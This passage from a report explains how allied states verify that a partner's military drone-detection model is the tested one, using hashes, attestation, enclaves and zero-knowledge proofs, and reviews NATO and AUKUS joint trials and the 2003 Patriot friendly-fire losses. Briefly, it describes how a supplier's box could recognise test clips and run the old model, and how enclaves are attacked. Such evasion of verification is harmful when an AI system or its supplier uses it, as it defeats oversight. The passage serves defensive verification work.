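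A hash handed over in advance is a commitment, because the supplier can't later swap the model and claim it is the same one. The hash does leak a little information, since an ally that suspects the model is just a free one from the internet could hash the free one and compare. The supplier can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

The supplier should hash everything that affects the detections, including the weights, the thresholds and the software that prepares the video. If the hash covers only the weights, someone could raise the alert threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 and the hash would still match. Settings that the receiving state controls, such as a mask over a busy road, can go in a separate file with its own hash.

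For the drone model, the procedure could go like this:

1. Before the first flight, the supplier hashes the configuration, signs the hash and gives it to the receiving state.
2. The test unit shows that it has loaded that configuration, and the crews fly their 200 flights.
3. The test report gives the hash next to the results.
4. Every fielded unit shows the same hash when it starts. The command system ignores detections from any unit that doesn't.
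5. Each update arrives with a new hash, which goes on the approved list only after the update has passed its own tests.

A system can show the tested model's 64-character label while running a different model, because any program can print those characters. Between allies, this is most likely to happen by accident, such as when an installer copies in the new model but leaves the old label in place.

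### Keeping the tested box in a cupboard

The receiving state can catch that kind of mistake without special hardware. During the test, its engineers save the model's confidence scores on a few hundred clips, and later they play the same clips to the fielded unit. The scores should match if the model is unchanged, but retraining will almost certainly alter some of them, if only in the third decimal place.

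Even an unchanged model can give slightly different scores on different processors, because they add numbers in a different order and round differently. *TOPLOC*, a 2025 method for checking language models despite such differences, condenses the model's internal activity into 258 bytes for every 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). In its experiments, it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. The checker needs its own copy of the weights, though, so someone like the supplying government's quality inspectors would have to check the drone model.

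Replaying old clips won't stop a supplier that wants to cheat, because a box could store the old model and run it whenever it detects a familiar clip. A better check is for the state to buy one extra box, test it, and lock it away. If doubts arise later, engineers can film something new, run it through both boxes, and compare the outputs. A fielded box running a different model could then pass only by detecting that it was being tested. The check takes one extra box and an afternoon, and it gives a surprising amount of assurance to a state that has no access to the model.

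### How attestation works

With attestation, the state relies on the chip to report what the box is running, instead of on the box's own software:

1. At the factory, the chip maker puts a secret key inside each chip, where software can't read it, and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the box starts, the chip hashes each layer of software before running it, beginning with the firmware and ending with the program that runs the model. That program hashes the model and its settings before loading them.
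3. The receiving state sends the box a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the hashes and the random number together with its secret key.
5. The state checks the signature with the public key and compares the hashes with those in the test report. The random number rules out a recording of the answer from test day.

Somebody also has to read the source code of the program that hashes the model, then compile it and check that the compiled program's hash matches the one the chip reported. Otherwise the chip may correctly identify a program that gives a false hash for the model. The supplier can usually share this code because it contains no weights.

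Confidential computing adds secrecy by running programs in an enclave, a closed area that the processor sets aside and whose memory it encrypts so that even the machine's owner can't read it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to test a model when its developer and its auditor don't trust each other. The enclave creates a new pair of keys and attests the public one. After the developer and auditor check the attestation, the developer sends the model and the auditor sends the test, both encrypted so that only the enclave can decrypt them. The enclave runs the test and releases a single result, signed together with the hashes of the model, the test code and the data. A second enclave then serves the model to users, and stops if the model's hash doesn't match the audited one. The paper suggests that the operator of a self-driving car could use this after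 an accident to prove that the audited model was driving.

### Who holds the chip, and who made it

All of this depends on the chip maker. If thieves copied the maker's signing keys, or a government ordered the maker to use them, a false attestation would look just like a true one. A receiving state that buys an American component on an American chip is to some extent trusting the United States for both the component and the attestation. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several makers' chips, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. But a single compromised chip is then enough to leak the model and the test.

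Keeping the box at the airfield rather than at the supplier's site gives the receiving state better evidence about which model it is running, but increases the risk that the supplier's weights will be stolen. The receiving state could attack the box with laboratory equipment and might extract the weights, but it would gain nothing by forging an attestation, since it would only deceive itself. At the supplier's site, the weights are safe, but the supplier has the opportunity to tamper with the chip and possibly a reason to do so.

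Researchers have repeatedly found ways around enclaves. Some attacks infer secrets from timing or patterns of memory use, and others interfere with the hardware so that the processor gets the location of its protected memory wrong. The Italian technology firm noze points out in *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* that the declared protections of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chip don't cover sophisticated physical attacks. Makers can fix some flaws with new firmware, and since an attestation lists the firmware version, the receiving state can reject a box without the fix. But a box with no outgoing connection can't look up which versions have become unsafe, so someone has to bring the list to the airfield by hand.

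### Trials in sealed environments

Schnabl and colleagues built a working prototype on Amazon's cloud in 2025. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the gap between an ordinary processor without an enclave and a GPU. The enclave itself only roughly doubled the cost, and most of the rest of the increase came from running without a GPU.

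The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU, which also had room for longer inputs. The drone model is only 200 megabytes, so it would not need compression. But if a larger component has to be compressed to fit in the enclave, the receiving state should field the compressed version, because that is the version it tested.

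Enclaves on GPUs avoid much of the slowdown. In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tried one with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, puts the slowdown from the enclave at less than 5%. The trial involved no real secrets, because an old public model, GPT-2, stood in for Anthropic's and five rows of public data stood in for the institute's. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Computation took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run, which would probably take two defence ministries much longer.

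OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how two outside bodies tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in enclaves in August 2026. The auditing institute AVERI used unpublished prompts from the benchmark consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the answers. The enclaves ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators relied on attestation to keep Google out of them. A receiving state whose ally hosts the drone model is in a similar position.

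In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) of Google DeepMind present the trial mainly as a defence against models that have seen the test questions, and they give no scores. The trial shows that two organisations can complete a test while keeping real secrets from each other, and a supplier's security officials will ask about this first.

### Proofs that need no special chip

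A zero-knowledge proof does a similar job with mathematics. The supplier commits to the weights, runs the model on a frame, and produces a proof that the committed weights give these detections for that frame. The receiving state can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting any chip maker.

Many of these systems turn the calculation into a statement about polynomials. The prover lists the intermediate results of the model's additions and multiplications and commits to the list. If an entry is wrong, a polynomial built from the list will differ from the one that correct arithmetic would give. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points. So if the checker picks a point at random from 10¹⁸ possible ones, the chance that the two agree there is at most one in a trillion. The checker needs only a few values at that point instead of the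 whole list, and the prover masks them with random numbers so that they reveal nothing about the weights.

Until recently this was far too slow for large models. *DiFR* reported in November 2025 that one system needed about 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) per token for a language model with 7 billion weights. Another system, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds for a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights.

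A year later, the largest model was about 30 times bigger. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. FlashProve handles a version of Meta's Llama 4 with 400.7 billion weights, of which the model uses only about 16 billion for any one token. According to *Maverick* (2026), proving one token after a 1,024-token prompt takes 58.8 seconds, and checking the proof takes about 21 seconds. In batches of 24, the time per proof falls to about nine seconds. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times what it takes to run the model.

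*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved every step of a 4,096-token run of a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, using 41 to 50 times as much computing as the run itself. But Sable doesn't hide the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them, so a supplier that keeps its weights secret couldn't use it as it stands.

Both systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, since ordinary computer arithmetic rounds unpredictably. In Solberg's tests on ordinary text, this version's first choice of next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions, so a receiving state would have to both test and field the whole-number version. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) aims to prove the outputs of models as companies run them, but this work is at an earlier stage. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds, and part of the argument that nothing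 leaks is still missing.

All these figures are for language models. If the overhead were also 50 times for the drone model, and the model took 10 milliseconds per frame, each proof would take half a second. An airfield with 20 cameras produces 500 frames a second, so every second of video would need 250 seconds of proving. Proving every detection would therefore be infeasible, but proving a random frame every minute would be easy.

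A supplier could also prove a test score. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how to package such proofs into a certificate that a model achieved a stated result on a stated data set. Proving the results for a thousand 20-second clips, which contain 500,000 frames, would take just under three days. The receiving state should insist on choosing the clips, or at least on seeing them. Otherwise a supplier could provide a valid proof that its model finds 95% of the drones, but use only easy clips.

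### Checking only part of the calculation

Methods that need less computation check a random part of the work. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) does this layer by layer and includes one run on a model with 70 billion weights. Such a model has 80 layers. If a cheat altered only one layer and the checker examined eight at random, a single check would have a 10% chance of catching it, and 50 checks would have a 99.5% chance. Swapping in a different model would normally change every layer, so the first check would expose it.

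*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes an even lighter version. The prover commits to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then opens a few randomly chosen paths through the network, which the checker verifies in about 12 milliseconds. In the paper's comparison, zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof. Each opened path reveals the weights along it, so if the supplier wants to keep its weights secret, the two states would have to limit how many paths the checker can open.

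None of this shows the receiving state how the supplier trained the model. Researchers are also working on proofs of training, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models with up to 13 billion weights. Its time of 130.6 seconds for the largest model is for a 512-token challenge, a tiny fraction of a training run.

### A mock warhead in Norway

Britain and Norway started working on a similar problem in 2007. An inspector who verifies nuclear disarmament has to confirm that a closed container holds a real warhead, but must not learn the design, which could help other countries build one. A radiation detector could confirm this, but its raw readings would reveal some of the design. The two countries therefore developed an information barrier, sealed electronics that process the readings and output only an agreed, unclassified result, which in the simplest form is a green or red light.

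The UK-Norway Initiative's joint paper (2010) describes a rehearsal of these visits, held in Norway in June 2009. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear-armed host, and Britain played the country sending inspectors. The inspectors followed the dismantlement of a mock weapon containing a radioactive cobalt source. In 2010 the countries swapped roles, so each practised both protecting secrets and inspecting. Allies could easily copy this for AI by having each test one of the other's components.

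The barrier protects the secret, but both sides then have reason to doubt the barrier itself, since the host might have rigged it to show green or the inspectors might have hidden a recorder in it. According to a UK government summary of this research, both sides must approve any equipment as meeting an agreed specification, unable to acquire sensitive information and limited to agreed tasks. *The United Kingdom Norway Initiative further research* (UK-Norway Initiative, 2015) reports that Britain and Norway designed the barrier's hardware and software together for this reason and were still working on it in 2015. By then they had also run six exercises with students from six countries to study what makes people trust an inspection.

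A separate exercise by the United States and Britain in 2010 and 2011 ran into trouble over this. FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* recounts that the inspectors didn't expect to have to justify how they checked the equipment or why they rejected a piece of it, while the hosts expected an equal say. The two countries were among the world's closest allies and this was only an exercise, but they still argued because nobody had settled the rules beforehand.

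One remedy is to build ten identical boxes. The inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and take the other nine apart. A host that rigged one box would go undetected one time in ten, and a host that rigged two or more would always be caught. The same approach would work for the drone model if the boxes arrive without the weights. The receiving state could dismantle a couple at random, and the supplier could then load the encrypted weights into the rest.

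Methods for verifying warheads only partly apply to AI models. An information barrier can check for plutonium because plutonium gives off known radiation, but no equivalent signal shows that a model can find drones in sleet. The receiving state can, however, use the AI component and measure its performance directly, which no warhead inspector can do with a warhead. A model's identity is also easier to establish, since its hash either matches exactly or doesn't. But a model can be replaced in seconds, whereas swapping a warhead takes a crane and a lorry, so the hash has to be checked at every start-up and not just once.

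### What a match is worth

None of these methods shows that a model works well. A supplier could hash and attest a detector that misses half of all quadcopters, and could prove that the detector produced each of its outputs. A match lets the receiving state apply the test results to the system it received, so the value of a match depends on how good the test was.

| Method | What it can prove | What it does not prove |
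|---|---|---|
| Seals and a locked room | Nobody has opened the box since the test | Which model a later update put in it |
| Hash in the test report | Two files are identical, if someone can hash both | Which file a sealed box is running |
| New clips played to the fielded box and the tested one | Both give the same scores on those clips | They would agree on a rare input, or when nobody is checking |
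| Attestation | Which software and model the box loaded, if the chip and its keys are sound | The software does what its makers claim |
| Confidential computing | The computer's owner could not read the weights or the test, unless an attack on the chip succeeded | The test was a sensible one |
| Zero-knowledge proof of an output | The committed model gave this output for this frame | The output is right, or the frame really came from the camera |
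| Zero-knowledge proof of a score | The committed model got this score on a stated set of clips | The clips resemble the receiving state's airfield |

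## Testing national systems together

Allies have to test their systems together, because a component can pass every test with one state's equipment and still cause trouble once it joins a network. Suppose the drone model has passed its flights at the airfield, and its hash matches the one in the test report. The receiving state's engineers have tested it only with their own equipment, but the state now wants to connect it to a neighbour's radar, another ally's interceptors and a command system that several nations share.

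Allied systems can interoperate at three layers. Allies can exchange data, run each other's models, or let another ally's operators control their equipment. Success at one layer is only weak evidence that the systems will work together at another.

### Sending data, swapping models, handing over control

At the data layer, the drone-detection model sends each detection to the neighbour's command system with a position, a time and a confidence score. To test this, a crew can fly a quadcopter that records its own position and compare the record with the track on the neighbour's screen. A typical failure is a slow clock. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 60 metres in three seconds, so a clock error of that size could make the neighbour's system show the drone twice, once from its own radar and once from the model.

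At the model layer, an ally runs the supplier's model on different equipment, such as its own patrol drones. Testers can run the same video clips through both sets of equipment and compare the detections before any flight. A typical failure comes from the software that prepares the picture. Suppose the supplier's software cuts each 1,920-pixel-wide frame into tiles, while the ally's shrinks the whole frame to 640 pixels wide. A distant quadcopter then appears four pixels wide instead of 12, and the model misses it. No error message appears because the model itself is working normally.

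At the control layer, an operator from one nation takes over another's equipment, such as an interceptor. Testers should order a handover while a target drone is in the air, cut the link halfway through, and see who is in control. In a typical failure, each operator assumes that the other is controlling the interceptor, or both can command it at once. The states also have to agree whose rules apply after the handover. If only one of them requires an operator to confirm each shot, the software has to switch rules when control passes, which testers can check with an unloaded gun.

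### Two systems that both report 0.8

Confidence scores need separate testing because a misleading score can pass through a network without triggering an error. Detectors often produce scores that look like probabilities but aren't.

Suppose the supplier's model and the neighbour's own model are tested in the same trial, in which half the tracked objects are drones and half are birds. For each model, testers pick out 200 tracks that it scored at about 0.8. Drones account for 180 of the supplier's tracks and 120 of the neighbour's. A score of 0.8 therefore corresponds to a 90% chance of a drone with the supplier's model and a 60% chance with the neighbour's. A command system that raises an alarm at 0.8 from either model applies two different standards, and an operator who sees both scores on one screen has no way to know this.

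Engineers can use such a trial to calibrate each model by building a table that converts its scores into probabilities. The table holds only for the mix of drones and birds in the trial. If one tracked object in 100 is a drone on an ordinary day, a score of 0.8 means about an 8% chance of a drone from the supplier's model and 1.5% from the neighbour's, assuming each model still scores drones and birds as it did before. It is safer for allies to exchange a ratio. The supplier's model is nine times as likely to give a score of 0.8 to a drone as to a bird, and the neighbour's model is 1.5 times as likely. Each state can combine that ratio with its own estimate of how common drones are. Retraining can shift the scores, so each version of a model needs a new table.

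### Federated Mission Networking and CWIX

NATO works on the data layer mainly through Federated Mission Networking, a set of common specifications for the networks that nations bring to an operation. The specifications are meant to let their forces connect from the first day, and NATO issues them in numbered generations called spirals. In June 2026, a 15-person team from a NATO corps headquarters in Greece worked on verifying and validating Spiral 5, according to NRDC-GR (2026).

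A compliance test checks whether a system follows the specification, for example by sending it a standard message and examining the reply. NATO has been developing a tool called INSPECT to run these tests automatically around the clock, so that developers can find faults before they test with allies. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *CWIX25 Delivers Digital Interoperability for NATO & Nations* (2025) describes the tool as nearly ready for use.

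Much of the testing between nations happens at CWIX, a three-week exercise held every year in Bydgoszcz, Poland. *CWIX 2026* (Sommer, 2026) describes how Swiss specialists connected their systems to those of partner nations and ran scripted scenarios. In some, each nation simulated its own forces inside a shared environment. In others, one nation's simulation fed another nation's command system to test whether an ally's tracks appeared in the right place. The Swiss also tested data labels, which control what information may leave a network. When something fails, the engineers fix it and try again, often with the other nation's engineers nearby.

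The exercise is growing. In 2025, nearly 3,000 people ran more than 25,000 tests on over 570 capabilities, NATO's word for anything from a chat service to a command system. For 2026, NATO Joint Force Training Centre's *CWIX 2026. Interoperability That Delivers* (2026) gives more than 4,000 people, 30,000 tests and 600 capabilities. NATO bodies disagree on the totals. NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026) counted 46 nations, while NCIA (2026), NATO's communications agency, counted 41 and put the number of tests at more than 25,000. None of these accounts gives the share of tests that succeeded, so the numbers measure the size of the exercise, not how well the systems worked together.

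Six hundred capabilities form 179,700 possible pairs, so even 30,000 tests, each covering a different pair, would leave about five in six untested. Many of those pairs will never need to work together, and common specifications exist partly so that engineers can check a system once against the standard instead of against every partner. But that check covers only what the standard specifies. For example, a format check could confirm that a confidence score is in the right field and between 0 and 1, and both models in the earlier example would pass it.

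### AI at the exercise

AI has been a small part of CWIX. In 2025 the AI systems on show included NATO's Maven Smart System. Canada brought a tool that uses language models to analyse and translate material about cyber threats and identify its source. *CAFCYBERCOM showcases new AI cyber tool at NATO exercise* (Daniel, 2026) reports that five part-time soldiers built the tool in about six months, and that it was the only AI-driven capability in the cyber part of the exercise.

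The Canadian tool had to pass its findings into a wider picture of operations, which is a good test of the data layer. This does not test whether the findings were right, and Daniel gives no error rate. If the tool places a hacker in the wrong city, a working connection will show the commander that wrong city on the allied map.

NATO tested counter-drone systems in two stages in 2026, an approach that would also suit the drone model. Companies first showed that their systems could connect securely and exchange information using common standards. The best performers then went on to Baltic Trust, a field exercise in Latvia in August (NCIA, 2026). This order saves range time because the first stage screens out systems that can't send a message before anyone flies drones to test them.

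NATO is also testing whether AI can connect command systems that were never designed to work together. Cazalet saw this in DiBaX, one strand of the October experiments in Latvia. Shephard's *NATO looks for answers to overcome standards hurdles and improve procurement* presents the approach as potentially faster than going through NATO's standards committees. Speed matters because an ally may need to connect a new interceptor in weeks.

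An AI translator between two networks is another component to test. It might turn "unidentified" in one system into "hostile" in the other while keeping every message correctly formatted. Engineers could translate 1,000 messages into the other system's format and back, then compare them with the originals. That would expose lost information but could miss an error that the return translation reverses, so an operator on the receiving side would also need to read out what the screen shows.

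### AUKUS: models that change in flight

Australia, Britain and the United States have gone beyond sharing data to testing AI systems together. The first AI and autonomy trial under Pillar II, the advanced technologies programme of their AUKUS partnership, took place on 28 April 2023 at Upavon in southern England. The three countries flew a joint swarm that detected and tracked military targets in real time. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial*, they exchanged AI models and retrained models while the aircraft were in flight.

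This is the model layer, and it needs more trust than the supplier in the running example has offered. It also creates a problem for the usual way of testing, because a model that changes in flight no longer matches the hash in its test report. A command system that accepts only tested versions would have to reject it unless the allies had agreed on rules for updates. Upavon is good evidence that three nations can move a working model between their aircraft. But the department doesn't report how many targets the swarm found, or whether the retrained models found more than the old ones, so there is hardly any evidence of how well the model worked afterwards.

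The 2024 trials, held within Project Convergence, a large experiment that the US Army hosts, added a simulated attack. A British RedKite drone looked for opposing forces, helped by a plug-in for a map application that soldiers already use, and adjusted its search as data came in. A second drone supplied detailed pictures for confirmation. The information went to an operations centre, where a uniformed "AI officer" reviewed it before triggering a simulated strike by an Australian XT-8 drone. According to GPS World's *AUKUS conducts trials for autonomous, AI-enabled sensing systems*, the officer authorised the strike once the target was verified.

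A British aircraft found the target, an officer approved the attack, and an Australian aircraft carried it out. The officer's approval is a real check only if the officer has independent evidence and time to examine it. The second drone's pictures helped provide that evidence. A stricter trial would have included false targets and counted how many the officer rejected, but no such count is public.

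An AUKUS team also retrained models and loaded them onto the drones during the trials, according to the UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*. Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUKUS Tests Autonomous, AI-enabled Sensing Systems* reports that Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon official responsible for trusted AI, said the partners could collect data, train a model, test it and adapt to an unexpected threat in less than ten hours. This is one of the few performance figures from any AUKUS trial.

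A ten-hour cycle is impressively fast when an enemy has just changed its camouflage, but it leaves little time for testing. A crew that flies 20 times a day would need about three days to complete the 59 flights of a zero-failure test, so testing within the cycle presumably relies mostly on recorded or simulated data.

Sablon also said that the partners can now use any combination of data sets, models, algorithms and platforms across the three countries. If each country brings one data set, one model design and one type of drone, there are 27 combinations, of which three are purely national and 24 are new to all three countries. At 59 flights each, testing all 27 would take 1,593 flights, so the partners would have to choose which combinations they intend to use.

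### Jamming and false positions

An opponent will try to break the connections that these trials depend on. The UK government mentions AUKUS tests of ways to protect armoured vehicles from electronic warfare, lasers and attacks on GPS, but does not describe the tests' design or results.

For a camera mounted on a robotic vehicle, such a test should cover at least two faults. If jamming cuts the link, the operator's screen should show that the camera has stopped sending data, so that the operator doesn't mistake a lack of detections for a clear sky. If a false GPS signal makes the vehicle report its position 300 metres too far east, the neighbour's interceptor will fly to the wrong place. Testing the model alone would not reveal this second fault, because the model would detect the quadcopter as well as before.

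### Thirty capabilities off the Australian coast

At sea, the partners have concentrated on the systems used to control uncrewed vehicles. In October 2024, operators in the United States controlled uncrewed systems near Jervis Bay in Australia, while operators at Jervis Bay controlled others off the American coast, according to the Australian Department of Defence. Operators at a centre in Australia have also controlled Excalibur, a large British underwater vehicle, in British waters.

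Maritime Big Play is the exercise series behind much of this work. Its late 2025 edition brought more than 200 military staff, scientists and company engineers to Australia's east coast to test about 30 new capabilities in a tactical setting. The engineers adapted their products as problems appeared. David Nockels, who leads the Australian side of Pillar II, says in the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* that an Australian underwater vehicle, Speartooth, served as a test bed for payloads from all three countries.

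Fixing products during the exercise helps the companies, but each result then applies only to the version tested that day. The public accounts leave out how many of the 30 capabilities worked, how long a handover took, and how often a link dropped.

Other trials have a similar gap. In July 2025 the partners ran jointly developed algorithms on an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft, using data from all three nations' sonobuoys, floating microphones used to detect submarines. The Australian Department of Defence says the algorithms let forces find submarines faster than human operators could alone, but it does not say how much faster or how many false contacts the algorithms produced. In the same exercise, AI-equipped air, land and sea systems carried out simulated strikes against an amphibious landing. A trial on Salisbury Plain in March 2026 linked national drones through a shared command hub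 in near real time.

Nockels explains that much of the work is classified, which is a fair reason to withhold a detection rate. The three governments may well have good figures, but a fourth country deciding whether to rely on an AUKUS component can't use figures it hasn't seen. It should ask for them before treating a "successful" trial as test evidence.

The need for joint testing will grow soon. In May 2026 the partners announced a project to develop payloads for underwater vehicles, which each country can buy from the others and fit to its own vehicles. Deliveries are due to start in 2027. The payloads should be easier to share than they would have been at the time of the Upavon trial, because most military technology can now move between the three countries without an export licence.

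### Why parts that pass alone can fail together

*Lessons in Learning* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, opens with a fictional battle in 2035. A commander sends two armed drones from different manufacturers after a suspected enemy tank. One classifies it as an enemy tank, while the other classifies it, with high certainty, as a friendly personnel carrier. Jamming prevents any human from resolving the disagreement, and the drones' batteries are running down. Each drone may have passed its own tests, and the link between them may be working properly, but nobody decided in advance what they should do when they disagree.

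A conversion table for the scores would only partly help here. Even if both drones are right 95% of the time when they report high certainty, they can't both be right about this vehicle, and the table wouldn't show which one to believe. Because attacking a friendly vehicle is much worse than sparing an enemy one, the allies might adopt a simple rule that any credible report of "friendly" stops the attack, although this would let some enemy tanks escape.

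Human crews learn common procedures, such as who gives way and who fires first. Autonomous systems need an equivalent, which CNAS calls behavioural standards. Existing technical standards mostly cover how machines communicate. Suppose two allies defend an airfield with interceptors that each go for the nearest drone. In national trials against single drones, both interceptors hit every time. When two drones attack together, both interceptors chase the same one and the other gets through. Neither maker could have found this problem by testing its own interceptor alone.

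Networks can also make one mistake look like agreement between systems. Suppose the drone model misidentifies a gull as a drone, with a calibrated confidence of 60%. The neighbour's system passes the track on, and it returns to the airfield under a new label. If the command system starts from even odds and treats these two reports of the same detection as independent, it raises the figure to 69%. If the track circulates again, the figure rises to 77%. Testers can catch this by inserting one false track and checking whether its score climbs.

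CNAS recommends that testers share simulation tools, so that developers can try their systems against each other long before a live trial, and that the test community certify that systems can work together. Its proposals are for the American armed services, which all answer to one defence secretary. Allies have no shared official who can order a company in another country to change its software. In a separate article, CNAS (2025) argues that allies should lay the foundations now, while each is still building up its own AI.

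### The Tornado and the Patriot battery

The best-documented failure of this kind occurred at 2348 GMT on 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, when an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait and killed both crew. The failure involved no machine learning. Patriot's computers followed rules that engineers had written, and a human crew launched the missile.

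The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair and had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet towards Ali Al Salem air base. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them.

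Patriot identified anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an electronic challenge. Its criteria were very broad because they were based on the many such missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

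In identification friend or foe (IFF), a ground station sends a signal, called a challenge, and a friendly aircraft answers automatically. Patriot could use two modes. Mode 4 was encrypted, and the battery's equipment for it was working, but the Tornado didn't answer. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, which the cockpit might not have displayed. Ground crew had checked the IFF before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times. There is no firm evidence that the IFF answered any challenge during the flight. Mode 1 was a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes into the battery.

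The battery was also largely cut off because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. It had to reach its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

The board says the crew had about a minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at under ten seconds, perhaps because they measure from different points. FlightGlobal reports that the operators were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks. The board considered them fully trained, but for generic threats and not for false alarms. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its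 path changed.

The American investigation found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew had followed their rules of engagement, and the Tornado had followed the published speeds and heights for its return. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria and the routes, which planners had drawn without enough regard for where the Patriots were.

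### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record for the whole war. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the board counted eight certain successes and one probable one. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days. If a rule misclassified just one in 4,000 of those flights as a missile, it would produce about ten false alarms, more than the nine real missiles.

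The advisers found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and were puzzled that nobody had fixed it. They also found that the main American air defence systems did not share and match their tracks, as people had assumed they did. Patriot's operation was largely automatic, which suited defending against a heavy missile attack but not operating among many friendly aircraft.

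John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who led a later review of the Patriot crews' performance, found that a series of operational tests had already shown the system misclassifying its targets. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and the crews' training did not cover it.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders tried to add a human check, which contributed to a second loss. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor found and destroyed a US Navy F-18,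 killing the pilot. The standby order and the automatic mode each made sense alone, but together they allowed an order to prepare the launchers to trigger a launch.

The US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. That made another mistake much less likely, but it also largely removed Patriot from the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get permission to fire.

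The British commander who reviewed the inquiry wanted every aircraft to exchange an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every way the Tornado's IFF could fail. The board asked for closer coordination between airspace planners and the people who run operations. By May 2004 the Ministry of Defence was carrying out the recommendations.

The US Army rewrote software and tested a new battalion coordination centre so that the decision to fire would no longer rest with two people in a van. During a trial of these changes, Hawley still saw dropped tracks, lost connections and friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003. By 2017 trainees were practising similar incidents and learning to question the computer's classification, but their courses had not become much longer.

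The receiving state can run the missing test at its airfield in an afternoon. It would connect the partner's model, the neighbour's radar and an unloaded gun, disconnect the link to headquarters, and fly one of its own quadcopters home along the usual route with the drone's identification signal switched off. The operators should not know which flight is the test.

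## Accepting, monitoring and withdrawing a partner's system

The drone model has now passed its flight tests at the airfield, its hash check and its test on the neighbour's network. Suppose it also stayed within the limit of two false alarms a day. These tests don't cover snow, other airfields or use with a gun. An official can still accept the model for the tested conditions, list the untested ones, and decide in advance what would make the state stop relying on it.

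### A one-page acceptance

The document for the drone model could read like this:

1. Task: the model alerts operators to quadcopters between 200 and 800 metres from the fixed cameras. It does not cue a gun or an interceptor.
2. Human approval: an operator checks the video or the radar before passing an alert to a weapon crew, and the duty commander authorises any shot.
3. Exclusions: the acceptance does not cover the coastal airfield, where nobody has tested the model on seabirds. It does not cover snow until the crew has flown a winter trial.
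4. Version: only the configuration with the listed hash may run, at a threshold of 0.7.
5. End date: the acceptance lapses after 12 months unless someone signs it again.
6. Fallback: the old radar and two observers with binoculars take over, and the crew practises this once a month.
7. Suspension: reliance on the model stops after four misses in 20 check flights, more than 28 false alarms in a week, or a hash that isn't on the list.

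The person responsible for the airfield's defence should sign, not the head of the project that obtained the model. The end date means that the model drops out of use if everyone forgets about it.

The limit of four misses is a compromise. Suppose the crew makes five check flights a week on different days, or 20 every four weeks. A model that still detects 95% of drones would miss four or more in only 1.6% of four-week periods. Over the 13 periods in a year, the chance of at least one needless suspension is about 19%. If detection had fallen to 80%, the rule would trigger a suspension within four weeks 59% of the time and within 12 weeks 93% of the time. A stricter limit would lead to suspension sooner but also cause more needless suspensions, and operators who have seen several of those may start to ignore the rule.

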